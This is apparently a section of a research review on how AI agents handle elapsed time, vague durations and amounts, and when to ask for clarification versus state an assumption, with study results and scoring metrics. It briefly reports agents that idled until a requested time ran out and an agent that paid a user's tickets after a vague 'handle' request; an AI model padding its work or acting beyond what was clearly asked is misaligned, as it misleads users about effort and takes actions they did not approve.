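Agents can get better at waiting when they find out whether they waited too long. In *Learning to Wait*, She, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had agents predict how long to pause before checking on jobs in a simulated computer cluster. The agents used their knowledge of such jobs and examples in their context to keep both the delays and the number of checks low. They could learn from these jobs because each one finishes at a definite moment, whereas a user who said "in a while" may never mention that the reply came too early.

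### Noticing that time has passed

An agent also has to judge whether information is still recent enough to use. If a user asks for a share price and asks again ten minutes later, the agent should look it up again, but it can reuse a figure for the radius of the Earth. "Recent enough" is itself vague, and its meaning depends on how quickly that kind of information usually changes.

Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, tested 18 models on this judgment. They built 1,864 conversations from 76 scenarios, ranging from published regulations to stock trading. Each conversation ended with a question that the agent could answer from earlier messages or by calling a tool again. Each had three versions, with a small, medium or large time gap before the final question, and what counted as large depended on the scenario. At least five people judged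 each version, and the researchers kept the 3,016 of 5,592 versions that received a clear verdict.

For the other 46%, people were unsure or disagreed about whether the information was still fresh, so these were something like borderline cases. The models were therefore tested only on the easier questions.

The models still did badly. The score is the average of two percentages: how often a model called the tool when people wanted it to, and how often it refrained when people did not. Random guessing scores 50%. Without timestamps on the messages, the best model scored just above 55%, which is unsurprising because the models could not know how much time had passed. With timestamps, no model scored above 65%. Most models called tools more often when they saw timestamps, even when people preferred a direct answer.

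Models also called tools more often in longer conversations, whether or not they could see the time. Cheng and colleagues suspect that the models treat the number of messages as a sign of how much time has passed. Fewer than 4% of the passages in the Qwen3 models' written reasoning mentioned a timestamp.

A general reminder about elapsed time barely helped. Detailed example rules helped OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini considerably but did little for most other models. Training small open models on people's preferences greatly improved them, even on scenarios outside the training set, though the researchers had generated those scenarios by the same method as the training ones. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier.

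A newer study, *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026), found that noticing the time is not enough. The researchers gave five models conversations in which a user had booked an appointment, such as a medical check-up on 6 May. The notes included preparation advice and the user's plan to rest that night and continue preparing the next day. The user then returned on a later date and asked how to spend the evening. The conversations were synthetic and in Chinese, and other language models scored the 940 responses.

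Four of the five models almost always checked the clock when the question did not include the date. But when the appointment had already passed, 42 of the 92 scored responses that followed a clock check treated it as upcoming. In a larger set of 346 responses with visible reasoning, 342 noted that the date had passed, but 116 of those still told the user to prepare for the appointment.

The researchers then supplied more of the answer and compared matched responses:

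| What the model received | Treated the old appointment as upcoming, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Today's date in the question | 60% | 24% |
| A clock reading, already in the conversation | 59% | 26% |
| A note that the date had passed | 59% | 0% |

The models could do the arithmetic but often did not apply it. Four of them answered at least 69 of 70 direct questions about dates correctly. The user's old plan to rest "tonight" probably made the mistake more likely, because it could be reused as the answer to a question about the evening. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash never made the mistake after checking the clock, while its predecessor DeepSeek-V4-Flash made it in 20 of 24 cases.

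The note that the date had passed also led the models to use words suggesting that the appointment had taken place, which nobody had told them. This happened in 102 of 189 responses. The researchers counted these words automatically and included cautious mentions, so the true number of unfounded assumptions is lower.

In this experiment, the notes contained an exact date. If an agent's notes contain only "the user has an appointment soon", without the date of the remark, the agent can't tell how much time has passed since the user said it. Even with that date, it would have to decide how long "soon" lasts. A safer design saves the date of the remark and uses ordinary software to calculate how many days have passed.

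### Working "for a while"

Users can also ask an agent to "keep working on this for a while". No published test seems to have used such a phrase, but one has used exact durations. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) gave three agents 222 tasks, from science questions to research projects, and told them how many minutes or hours to work, using the words "for a full". Each agent did each task at three requested lengths, each usually four times the last, such as 1.25, 5 and 20 minutes. Fable 5.1 ran in Anthropic's Claude Code, and GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra ran in OpenAI's Codex.

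| | Fable 5.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished within 5% of the requested time | 4% | 39% | 63% |
| Finished too early | 55% | 13% | 3% |
| Finished too late | 41% | 48% | 34% |
| Typical factor by which it missed | 2.9 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Increase in working time when asked for 16 times as long | 1.9 times | 5.0 times | 12.1 times |

Fable mostly took as long as the task needed. Asked to spend 75 seconds on a chemistry question, it thought for ten minutes, checked the clock to pace itself, and answered after fifteen minutes. Running Fable in Codex and Astra in Claude Code changed the results only a little, so the difference between the two comes mainly from the models.

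An agent told to work "for a while" can therefore choose the wrong duration and then fail to keep to it. If it reads the phrase as 30 minutes and misses by a factor of 2.9, it works for about 10 minutes or almost an hour and a half. Telling the user "I'll work on this for half an hour" would then honestly state its choice but mislead the user about how long it will work.

An agent that keeps to the requested time may not work throughout. In 14 of 158 Astra runs that Ofengenden and Andriushchenko examined, the agent appeared to finish and then slept until the time was up. For nearly two thirds of the tasks, asking for the longest time brought the same score as asking for the shortest. If someone who says "for a while" cares more about effort than minutes, Fable's tendency to stop when it considers the task done could suit them better. That tendency suits them less for open-ended work, such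 as improving a program's speed, where there is always more to do, though Fable did respond more to the requested time on such tasks.

Agents also seem to decide when to stop based on the state of the work rather than the time elapsed. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (2026) examined long tasks with a maximum time. On one set of tasks, the agent chose to stop in 66% of runs, typically after 32% of the time allowed. In 87% of those cases it claimed the work was complete, and in 3% it mentioned time. Agents checked the clock in only 10% of runs. Stopping early did not violate the instructions, since a maximum does not require an agent to use all of the time.

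*Termination Lag* (2026) reports that coding agents typically spent 35% to 60% of their steps after they had found a correct solution. This is compatible with the previous result, though it seems to show the opposite. An agent that does not know its solution is correct keeps checking it, and once it is satisfied, it hands in the work however much time remains.

Models are also poor at predicting how long their own work will take, which matters when they tell users that something will take "a few minutes". Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, asked four models to estimate, in seconds, how long they would take on each of 68 tasks. The typical estimate was 6.1 times too long for GPT-5 and 3.6 times too long for GPT-4o, while two small open models typically underestimated. GPT-5 and GPT-4o often gave the time a person would need, which is what their training data mostly describes.

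The newer agents in *AgentTime* still tended to overestimate how long tasks would take, but by less. Each agent's median forecast was 15 minutes, while the median task took 13 minutes for Fable, 10 for Astra and 6 for Sol. On individual tasks, the forecasts were typically off by a factor of 2.6 to 3.8. Estimates made after the task were more accurate than forecasts if the session record contained clues such as file dates. Without those clues, Sol's estimates were typically off by a factor of 5.4 and the other two agents' by about 2.6.

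Vague words made even measuring these estimates harder. Garikaparthi's program for reading the models' answers counts "a few seconds" as 3 seconds. If a model gave that answer for a task that took 6 seconds, the program would record an estimate of half the actual time, although many people would call 6 seconds "a few".

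## When to ask, when to assume and when to give a range

A user tells an assistant, "Remind me in a while to take the bread out of the freezer." The assistant can respond in five ways:

- ask first ("How long should I wait?")
- state an assumption and proceed ("I'll remind you in 30 minutes")
- choose silently, by setting a timer for 30 minutes and replying "OK"
- choose something easy to undo, such as an early reminder that the user can postpone with one tap
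- answer with a range ("I'll remind you some time in the next hour")

A range works best when the user wants information. Someone who asks how much rice to cook for "a few" guests can use the answer "about 75 grams each, so 225 to 375 grams for three to five people", because they know how many guests are coming. Working out a range also shows whether the vagueness matters. If the user asks whether a few guests will fit around a table for eight, the answer is yes for any ordinary reading of "a few", so the model doesn't need to ask how many are coming.

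Timers and calendars rarely accept a range, though they could. Bowler, Bach and Pschetz (2022) designed Haze, a proposed addition to digital calendars that would let people enter events with an uncertain time, date or place. Other people would see the uncertainty and could negotiate the details. The designers used Haze as a starting point for interviews with 14 people.

Silently choosing a number is harmless when the user can see the result, such as a list of five options, but users can't object to a result they can't see. In Tabach's experiment, "slightly" and "drastically" led to the same allocation, and a one-line reply stating the new share would have exposed this.

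### When a question is worth asking

An assistant should ask what a user means when the expected loss that an answer would prevent outweighs the burden of asking. The loss is how much worse off the user is than if the assistant had known what they wanted, and the expected loss weights each possible loss by its probability. The burden includes the time the user spends reading and answering the question, the interruption, and any delay while the assistant waits.

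Uncertainty alone is not a reason to ask. If a user asks for "a few" jokes, the assistant should tell some even if it is quite unsure how many the user wants.

Suppose a user says "delete the old backups", and there is a 10% chance that the assistant's reading of "old" covers a file the user still needs. If replacing that file takes eight hours, the expected loss is 48 minutes, so a one-minute question is well worth asking. If the assistant instead moves the files to a folder from which the user can restore them in five minutes, the expected loss falls to 30 seconds, and asking takes more time than it saves, even though the assistant is just as unsure what "old" means.

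Some actions have no low-stakes version. In an example from *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026), a user tells an agent to "handle" a request, and the agent pays the user's overdue tickets.

The delay from asking also varies. A user who is still looking at the screen can answer in seconds, but an agent that asks at midnight and waits until morning can lose a night's work.

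### Choosing a delay for the reminder

To apply the rule to "remind me in a while", the assistant needs to estimate how often users mean each delay. Suppose 20% mean 15 minutes, 40% mean 30, 30% mean 60 and 10% mean 120.

If the assistant chooses 30 minutes, it is off by 15 minutes for users who meant 15, by 30 for those who meant 60 and by 90 for those who meant 120. The average error is 20% × 15 + 30% × 30 + 10% × 90 = 21 minutes. The middle column of the table shows the same calculation for the other delays. In the last column, each minute late counts five times as much as a minute early, as it might if the user has something in the oven.

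| Delay chosen | Average cost if early and late are equally bad | Average cost if late is five times as bad |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 30 | 30 |
| 30 minutes | 21 | 33 |
| 60 minutes | 27 | 111 |
| 120 minutes | 75 | 375 |

If being early and being late are equally bad, 30 minutes is best. It beats the average of the readings, 45 minutes, which misses by 24 minutes because a few long readings pull it up. If being late is five times as bad as being early, 15 minutes is best.

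A general rule gives both answers. Suppose the assistant has a delay in mind and considers adding one minute. Users whose reading is no longer than the current delay would get their reminder a minute later still, at a cost of L each. Users with a longer reading would get it a minute less early, which saves E each. The extra minute is worth adding as long as the second effect outweighs the first. The best delay is therefore the shortest one for which

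share of readings at or below the delay ≥ E / (E + L)

Statisticians call such a point a quantile. When being early and being late are equally bad, the right-hand side is 1/2, and the best delay is the median reading. In the example, the shares at or below 15, 30, 60 and 120 minutes are 20%, 60%, 90% and 100%, so the median is 30 minutes. If being late is five times as bad, the right-hand side is 1/6, or about 17%, and the best delay is 15 minutes. If being early is five times as bad, perhaps because the user is asleep, it is 5/6, or about 83%, and the best delay is 60 minutes. Shops face the same problem when they decide how many newspapers to order, since unsold copies and disappointed customers have different costs.

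The assistant needs only a rough estimate of how much worse lateness is than earliness. In this example, 15 minutes is a better choice than 30 once lateness is more than four times as bad. Near that point the choice hardly matters, as the values of 30 and 33 in the last column show. Errors in the distribution of readings matter more, and no published survey gives that distribution for "in a while".

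### Why stating the assumption usually beats asking

A question that reveals the exact delay eliminates the average miss of 21 minutes. Comparing that benefit with the effort of asking requires a common unit. Suppose that answering a question and correcting a stated assumption each take the user ten seconds, and that the user corrects the assumption only if the miss would bother them more than the correction. The table gives the average burden per user, in seconds, depending on how much each minute of error matters.

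| One minute's miss is as bad as | Choose 30 minutes silently | Ask | State 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds of effort | 2.1 | 10 | 2.1 |
| 0.5 seconds | 10.5 | 10 | 5.5 |
| 1 second | 21 | 10 | 6 |
| 10 seconds | 210 | 10 | 6 |

Asking is better than silently choosing a value once users would spend about half a second of effort to avoid each minute of error. But asking is never better than stating the assumption, because every user has to answer a question, while only those who object have to reply to a stated assumption. In the last two rows, the 40% of users who meant 30 minutes don't need to reply.

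This result ignores the second or two it takes to read the line. It also depends on users reading the line and replying in time. If half of them skip it, the last figure in the third row rises from 6 to 13.5, which is worse than asking. A stated number may also influence users, so someone who had an hour in mind might accept 30 minutes because it is already there.

Asking first is better when the action is irreversible or when a wrong assumption would spoil a lot of work before the user sees any of it. Asking is also better when there is no sensible default. For example, an assistant that knows nothing about a company's finances should not guess what "a modest budget" means.

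### When the user has no exact time in mind

Many people who say "in a while" have not settled on a time, so the assistant has no single right answer to find, unlike in the cases so far. Rong and colleagues found that people use such expressions partly to convey their own uncertainty. In their paper's opening example, "Remind me to get milk later this afternoon", the speaker may only want to be reminded before the shop shuts.

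Suppose that each user is equally happy with anything from half to twice their reading. Someone whose reading is 30 minutes then accepts any delay from 15 minutes to an hour. A 30-minute timer satisfies 90% of users. The other 10% mean two hours and would accept no less than one hour, so the timer is 30 minutes too early for them, and the average miss is 10% × 30 = 3 minutes. Asking a question could now reduce the average miss by only 3 minutes instead of 21, which makes it worth one seventh as much.

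Asking for an exact figure can also create false precision. A user asked "How many minutes?" has to produce a number, and may say "thirty, I suppose" without caring whether it is 30 or 40. If the assistant stores that as an instruction, the record will look as if the user wanted exactly 30 minutes.

A better question asks for something the user knows, such as "Do you need it by a certain time?" or "Within the next half hour, or later?" The second question works well even when the user has an exact time in mind. If the assistant assumes 30 minutes when the user answers "within half an hour" and 60 minutes when the user answers "later", the average error falls from 21 minutes to 9.

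A model can be justified in asking for an exact value even when the user doesn't have one in mind. A user who says "delete the old backups" may never have thought about a cut-off date, but the deletion requires one. Asking leaves this irreversible choice to the user, who will bear the consequences.

### How often research agents ask

The clearest evidence on how agents handle incomplete requests concerns missing information in general, of which vague amounts are one kind. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) studied deep research agents, which search the web over many steps and then write a long report with citations. A wrong assumption here wastes a lot of the user's time because they discover it only after reading the report.

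Three junior researchers used one of the agents, DR Tulu, for two weeks and rewrote any question whose answer disappointed them. In 176 of 203 cases (87%), the final version contained information that the first had lacked. This was most often the scope, such as a time period or a population, followed by a precise technical term and by preferences about the answer. The sample excludes questions that worked the first time, so 87% is not the share of all questions that are incomplete.

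Wen and colleagues then removed such details from complete questions in three existing test sets and gave both versions to three agents. A language model scored every answer against the complete question. These are the results for the largest set, with 499 questions from which the researchers had removed all the details they could:

| | DR Tulu | GPT-5.4 with search tools | Tongyi DeepResearch |
|---|---|---|---|
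| Asked the user | 0.2% | 18.1% | 1.2% |
| Stated an assumption and went on | 12.6% | 7.6% | 6.0% |
| Showed no sign of noticing | 87.2% | 74.3% | 92.8% |
| Score on complete questions (out of 1) | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| Score on stripped questions | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.33 |

On the other two sets, scores fell by more than a quarter for every agent. For example, one question was about a drug for bleeding after tonsil surgery. Without the mention of surgery, DR Tulu wrote mainly about patients who cough up blood, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. Agents asked for clarification in at most 13% of cases, although on one set DR Tulu stated an assumption about half the time. For DR Tulu and GPT-5.4, the only two agents whose citations the researchers could check, the cited sources supported the claims about as often as they did with the original questions, so readers would have had little reason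 to suspect a problem.

Other omissions did not lower the score. The agent's answer to a question about a drug for moderate-to-severe eczema got full marks with or without "moderate-to-severe" in the question, because the agent covered severe cases anyway. Removing preferences, such as the desired format, usually lowered scores less than removing scope. This fits the decision rule, which depends on how much the missing detail would change the answer. An agent that can ask only one question should probably ask about scope, which includes what the user means by "recent" studies.

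In three of the four conditions, answers with a stated assumption lost more quality than answers from agents that noticed nothing missing. This does not show that stating an assumption does harm, because the study did not randomly assign agents to state one or stay silent. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents notice a gap mainly when it is large, so the two groups would contain different questions. The scoring also did not reward warning the reader. If the assumption is wrong, a user who reads "I assumed you meant surgical patients" can see at once why the report is no use and what to add to the question.

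The results say little about how much asking would have helped, because the researchers do not describe any user who answered the agents' questions.

### Questions that users can answer

Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) measured how much answers to a model's questions help in software work. They had GPT-5 rewrite 500 real issues (reports of problems in software projects) with some information left out. A model could ask questions once, before a coding agent began work, and GPT-5 played the user and answered from the complete report. The project's own tests then showed whether the agent had solved the problem. The table gives results for 250 of these issues.

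| Who asked the questions | Questions per issue | Issues solved |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 22.4% |
| GPT-5 nano | 5.2 | 29.6% |
| GPT-5 | 5.1 | 35.6% |
| A small model trained for the purpose | 3.0 | 36.8% |
| Nobody, but the agent got the complete report | 0 | 41.6% |

Asking questions clearly helped. GPT-5's questions recovered about two thirds of the performance lost to missing information. The trained model did about as well, finishing three issues ahead of GPT-5, with 41% fewer questions. It asked about error messages and other evidence of what had gone wrong in 26% of its questions, compared with 10% for GPT-5, and this information seemed to help the coding agent most.

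As the number of questions per issue rose, the success rate levelled off and the user could answer a smaller share of the questions. The levelling off may be partly because harder issues attracted more questions. The simulated user never got tired or annoyed, so the best number of questions is probably lower with real people.

Vijayvargiya and colleagues counted a question as answerable if the complete report contained the answer. "Which Python version?" is usually answerable, but "What is the optimal version?" is not. They trained their model with several rewards, including one for answerable questions, and then trained it again without that one. The second version asked 2.5 questions per issue, and the agent solved 24.4% of issues, barely more than with no questions. They conclude that unanswerable questions do harm by filling the agent's context with useless material.

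On one issue, GPT-5 asked only questions that the user couldn't answer, GPT-5 nano asked only for information it already had, and the trained model asked nothing. A user with only a rough idea of a duration couldn't answer "How many minutes is a while?" either.

### Two methods for deciding when to ask

Two further methods try to make an agent ask only when it should. Each covers part of the decision rule.

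Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, trained a small model to watch an agent at work and decide after each tool call whether to ask the user something. During training, the researchers knew what the user really wanted. They measured how probable the model found a written description of that goal before and after the user's answer:

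reward = average log probability of the goal after the answer − average log probability before it

The average is taken over the words, or parts of words, in the description. If an answer raises the typical probability of each part from 0.5 to 0.6, the reward is ln(0.6 / 0.5), or about 0.18. Asking nothing leaves the probabilities unchanged and earns zero, which is better than asking a question whose answer makes the goal harder to predict. The simulated user gave details only in response to specific and relevant questions, because otherwise the model would have been rewarded for asking "Can you tell me more?"

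The researchers tested the model with five different agents on simulated customer service tasks for a shop and an airline. On average, the agents completed 23.6% of tasks without questions and 27.3% with them, and the model asked roughly 1.2 questions per task. With a larger model that lacked this training and asked 2.6 questions per task, the agents completed only 23.0%. As the researchers raised the maximum number of questions, the success rate rose at first and then levelled off or fell, as in the software study.

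An increase of 3.7 points is small, but there may have been little to gain. Telling one of the agents at the start everything the user wanted raised its success rate only from 15.4% to 18%, so most of its failures had other causes.

The reward measures how much an answer reveals, regardless of its importance, so the colour of a shirt and the date of a non-refundable flight could earn the same reward. Deng and colleagues say that a practical system should also weigh the benefit of a question against the burden on the user, which their reward does not include.

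The other method, from *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026), needs no training. At each step, the agent gives one score for how confident it is in its next action and another for how unclear the request is. A single confidence score would combine the two. An agent may be unsure because a shop has many similar shirts, in which case it should search carefully, or because the user didn't mention a size, in which case it should ask. The second score is 0 if the request specifies everything, 0.5 if it leaves at least one detail open and 1 if critical details are missing. At 0.5 or above, the agent must ask.

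Matsnev tested the method in a simulated shop and a simulated household, removing details from half the tasks, so that "put a mug on the desk" might become "put a mug somewhere". Agents were scored by F1, which combines the share of an agent's questions that concerned incomplete requests with the share of incomplete requests that led to a question. Averaged over five models, the method had a 73% higher F1 than a single confidence score on the household tasks, and it also did better on the shopping tasks.

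The method averaged 0.68 on household tasks, barely above the 0.67 an agent would score by asking about every task, since half the requests were incomplete. On shopping tasks it averaged about 0.46. The agents correctly chose whether to ask in about 68% of household tasks and 49% of shopping tasks, while guessing at random would be right 50% of the time. Results varied a lot between models. On shopping tasks, GLM-4.7 was right 72% of the time and GPT-OSS-120B only 21%.

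Reporting the extra number also lowered success slightly, from 28.6% with a simple confidence score to 27.0% with the new method across five sets of tasks. The agents that did worse spent much of their reasoning on whether the request was clear. GPT-5.1's stated confidence in its actions exceeded its success rate on every set of tasks, so a rule that relies on a model's own estimates uses biased figures.

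The scale is poorly suited to vague words. Its middle point describes a request that leaves a detail open about which the user "likely has a specific preference". A user who says "in a while" and would accept anything from 20 minutes to an hour has no such preference, but an agent could easily score the request at 0.5 because it gives no time. Since the threshold doesn't depend on how serious a mistake would be, the agent would then have to ask about the bread in the freezer just as it would about the backups.

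### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (version of 27 October 2025), the company's public document on how its models should behave, the assistant should weigh the harm a wrong assumption could do against the trouble a question would cause the user. It should first try to fill the gap from context, files or the web, and ask only if it is still unsure. If the question is trivial, it may be better to make an assumption that the user can correct. Unless a wrong assumption would be too harmful or the task is too unclear, the assistant should make an attempt and mention what would help it do better. Where possible, it should ask and start preliminary work at the same time.

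The document's examples show how the balance shifts:

| Request | What the assistant should do |
|---|---|
| Popular colleges in Rochester | Assume Rochester, New York, say so, and offer to switch |
| The roster of "the giants" | Ask which team, unless it knows which one the user supports |
| A Valentine's card for the user's husband | Ask about tone and memories |
| Translate code and output only code | Choose where the code will run, without asking |

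The instructions in the last example leave no room for conversation, so the model answer includes a code comment naming the environment the code is meant for. An agent does the same when it writes "user said 'in a while'" in the notes field of a calendar entry.

None of these examples involves a vague amount, but the same guidance applies. If a user says "remind me in a while", the assistant should choose a time and state it, because a question would be trivial and the user can easily correct the assumption. For "delete the old backups", the *Model Spec* asks the assistant to consider irreversible side effects and to seek confirmation for anything beyond what the request clearly implies. Deleting a backup from last month could well go beyond what "old" implies.

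OpenAI also says that when the assistant is unsure of a quantity, it should use round numbers with words like "about", or a range where appropriate. For example, if a user asks how many species of large animals died out in the last ice age, it may say "over 100" or "100–150" but not "127". Adding "about" is sensible because many readers take a bare round number as exact.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the *Model Spec* the company's formal framework for model behaviour. The spec describes what OpenAI wants its models to do, which may differ from what they do. In the study of research agents, GPT-5.4 asked for clarification more often than the other two models on the questions with the most detail removed, but on every question set it showed no sign of detecting the missing information in more than half of cases.

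In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic says that it generally favours good values and judgement over "strict rules and decision procedures", and that it tries to explain the rules it does want Claude to follow. Weighing the harm a mistake would do against the trouble of asking a question fits that approach better than a rule such as "ask whenever a request contains a vague word", because the model has to estimate both for each situation.

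## How miscalibration can be measured

To choose well between asking and assuming, an assistant needs a realistic idea of what users mean. Researchers need a right answer to check that idea against, but the right answer to "how many is a few?" isn't obvious.

### Three candidates for the right answer

The most natural benchmark for a model's interpretation is the number the speaker had in mind. Researchers could have people write requests, ask them privately what number they meant, and compare their answers with the model's. But a speaker may not have had a number in mind until asked. A single mismatch is also weak evidence of miscalibration. If the speaker meant five options and the model gave three, three may still have been the best guess from the words alone.

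Researchers could compare a model's interpretations with the distribution of readings across speakers. The model would be calibrated on "a few" if the probability it gave each number matched the share of people who take the phrase to mean that number. Surveys can measure these shares, but this standard ignores any information the model has about a particular user's habits.

The last possible standard is whether the user accepts the result. Someone who pictured three options may be just as happy with five. Users probably care most about getting a result they can accept, but their acceptance is weak evidence of what they meant by a vague word, since they may also accept a result because the options are good, they don't notice the number, or correcting it takes effort.

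The same answer can be right by one of these standards and wrong by another. Suppose a user who had five options in mind gets three and is satisfied. The assistant missed the user's intention, but it gave the number most people mean, and the result was acceptable. Test designers therefore have to decide which standard to use.

### Four kinds of error

A model can get vague words wrong in four ways, and each needs its own measure:

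| Error | Example | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong order | "Several" leads to fewer options than "a few" | Rank correlation |
| Shifted centre | A model reads "unlikely" as 20% and people read it as 15% | Difference between the averages |
| Wrong spread | A model always reads "a few" as 3, although people disagree | Wasserstein distance or continuous ranked probability score |
| Failure to adjust to context | A model reads "a few" as 3 to 5 for photos as well as for smartphones | Coverage of stated ranges in each context |

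The test in which a model turns a number into a word and back cannot replace any of these, because it compares the model only with itself.

The usual measure of order is Spearman's rank correlation, ρ (rho), which compares the ranks of the numbers and ignores their size. If n is the number of words and d is the difference between a word's rank among people and its rank in the model, then without ties

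ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

Suppose people order four words from smallest to largest as "a couple", "a few", "several" and "many", and a model reads them as 2, 3, 7 and 6. The last two words have swapped ranks, so the squared rank differences (d²) sum to 2 and Spearman's ρ is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. A model that read them as 20, 30, 60 and 70 would score 1, because ρ depends only on order. In *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?*, ρ fell to about 0 when the starting level was 75%. A score of 1 is not always the right target, because people may treat some of the words as synonyms.

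To compare the centres of the two sets of answers, researchers subtract the people's average from the model's. Belem and colleagues did this for each of their 14 probability expressions and averaged the absolute differences. Gemini was 4.1 points away from people and GPT-4 was 4.6, while individual people were 8.9 points from the group. Random answers would be about 25 points away. Absolute differences hide the direction of an error. A model that is 10 points too high for every expression gets the same score as one that is 10 points too high for half of them and 10 points too low for the rest, but only the first has the kind of upward shift that Petridis and colleagues found.

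A model can match people's average answer and still have the wrong spread. Suppose 50% of people read "a few" as 3, 30% as 4 and 20% as 5, which gives an average of 3.7. A model that answers 3 in 30% of cases and 4 in the other 70% also averages 3.7, but it never answers 5. The Wasserstein distance detects this difference by measuring the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other. Work is the share of answers moved multiplied by how far they move. Here, 20% of the model's answers must move from 4 to 3 and another 20% from 4 to 5, so the distance is 0.2 × 1 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.4.

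To test whether a model adjusts to context, researchers can ask it for a range that should contain, say, 80% of people's readings, then measure the share it does contain, called the range's coverage. They should calculate coverage separately for each context, because an average can hide errors. If a model's ranges contain every reading for smartphones but only 60% of the readings for photos, the average coverage is 80% and the model looks perfectly calibrated.

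Coverage alone rewards very wide ranges, since "1 to 1,000" contains almost any reading of "a few". The interval score, where lower is better, corrects for this by adding the width of the range to a penalty for readings outside it. For an 80% range, the penalty is 10 times the distance from the reading to the nearest end of the range. If a user means 7 by "a few", the range 3–5 scores 2 + 10 × 2 = 22, and 3–8 scores 5.

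When language models estimate facts, the ranges they give tend to be too narrow. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026), the ranges that models gave as 95% certain contained the true value only 9% to 44% of the time. More reasoning effort made the ranges wider, but they did not contain the true value significantly more often. *CausalDS* (2026) tested newer models on estimates of cause and effect and found that GPT-6 Astra's 95% ranges contained the true value 46% of the time. Across the twelve models in that test, 72% of the ranges that missed had roughly the right centre but were too narrow.

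These figures may not apply to vague words, because a range for "a few" has to cover people's disagreement about the word rather than the model's uncertainty about a fact. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* compared the models' ranges with known answers and adjusted the ranges accordingly, which brought coverage close to 95% in most cases. The same method might work for vague words, with survey respondents' interpretations in place of known answers.

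### Why a good guess and a good understanding differ

The next table compares four models with a group of users, of whom 50% read "a few" as 3, 30% as 4 and 20% as 5. The average miss is the mean distance between a model's answer and a randomly chosen user's reading.

| What the model answers | Difference between averages | Wasserstein distance | Average miss | Continuous ranked probability score |
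|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 3 | −0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Always 4 | +0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Always 5 | +1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 3, 4 or 5 in people's shares | 0 | 0 | 0.82 | 0.41 |

The model that always answers 3 has a Wasserstein distance of 0.7, because 30% of its answers would have to move by one and 20% by two to match people's answers. The model that reproduces people's spread has a perfect distance of 0, but it serves individual users worse because its answers vary at random, independently of what each user means. Its answer differs from the user's reading by one in 42% of cases and by two in 20%, for an average miss of 0.42 + 0.40 = 0.82, compared with 0.7 for the model that always answers 3. It matches the user's reading exactly only 38% of the time, compared with 50% for the model that always answers 3.

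The same thing happens with real data. In Belem and colleagues' survey, always giving the most popular answer would have scored higher than the average person did. The researchers acknowledge that their score penalises any departure from that answer, so they also compare whole distributions.

The ranking of the models changes again if errors in one direction are penalized more. Suppose a missing option is five times as bad as a surplus one. The average penalty is then 1.3 for always answering 5, 1.5 for always answering 4, 2.46 for reproducing people's spread, and 3.5 for always answering 3. The model that always answers 5 now makes the best choice, even though it has the largest Wasserstein distance.

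Understanding a vague phrase and acting on it need separate tests. If people split 50%, 30% and 20% over three meanings of "a few", a good model would report those shares when asked what people mean by the phrase, but would choose one number that suits the situation when acting on it. A researcher who sampled only the model's actions would see the same number every time and might wrongly conclude that the model has not learned that people disagree.

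The continuous ranked probability score, in the last column, suits the test of understanding. *Multivariate Forecasting Evaluation* (2019) gives its formula:

score = average of |X − y| − ½ × average of |X − X′|

Here y is one person's reading, and X and X′ are two independent draws from the model's distribution. The score is the average distance between X and y, minus half the average distance between X and X′. For the model that reproduces people's spread, both distances average 0.82 across everyone's readings, so the score is 0.82 − 0.41 = 0.41. For a model that always gives the same number, the second distance is zero, so the score is the average distance between that number and people's readings.

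Statisticians call this score proper because, as *Stabilizing distribution-free probabilistic forecasts* (2026) explains, a forecaster gets the lowest score on average by giving the true distribution. So a model cannot improve its expected score by overstating its confidence. The score also works with a single reading per context, whereas the Wasserstein distance requires enough readings to estimate a whole distribution. The score's disadvantage is that its best possible value is above 0 when people disagree. In the example, that value is 0.41, and the model that always answers 3 scores 0.29 above it.

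### TRAVELER

TRAVELER is one of the few benchmarks that test language models on vague time expressions. Kenneweg and colleagues built it by applying their survey method to household events. The events are synthetic, such as "Tom ate a risotto in the kitchen" with a date and time between January and September 2023. A model receives a list of 5 to 100 events and today's date, then answers a question about the events.

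The 3,300 questions fall into three equal categories. Explicit questions give a date, as in "Did Tom eat risotto in the kitchen on 2023-09-29?" Questions in the second category use an expression that is exact given today's date, such as "yesterday". Vague questions use the four expressions from the earlier survey, which range from "just" to "long time ago". Some questions have yes-or-no answers, others require a name or a count, and a few ask when something last happened.

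The first two categories have definite answers. For the vague questions, Kenneweg and colleagues repeated their survey for seven types of event, with 50 native English speakers for each. The events were up to two days old for "just" and "recently" and up to a week old for the other expressions. The median rating, from 0 to 1, serves as the probability p that the expression applies.

If several events match a question, the probability that the expression applies to at least one of them is

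P = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × …

A model scores P if it answers "yes" and 1 − P if it answers "no". In Kenneweg and colleagues' example, Tom ate risotto two hours ago and a week ago, and the question is whether he ate it "a long time ago". The two events are rated 0 and 0.75, so P is 1 − (1 − 0) × (1 − 0.75) = 0.75. Answering "yes" therefore scores 0.75, and answering "no" scores 0.25.

The formula treats each event as a separate chance for the expression to apply, so two events with a rating of 0.5 give P = 0.75. But if someone ate two risottos a week ago, a person who doesn't consider a week "a long time ago" will reject the expression for both. If half of people judge it this way, the right figure is still 0.5. The scores for "yes" are therefore probably too high when several similar events match.

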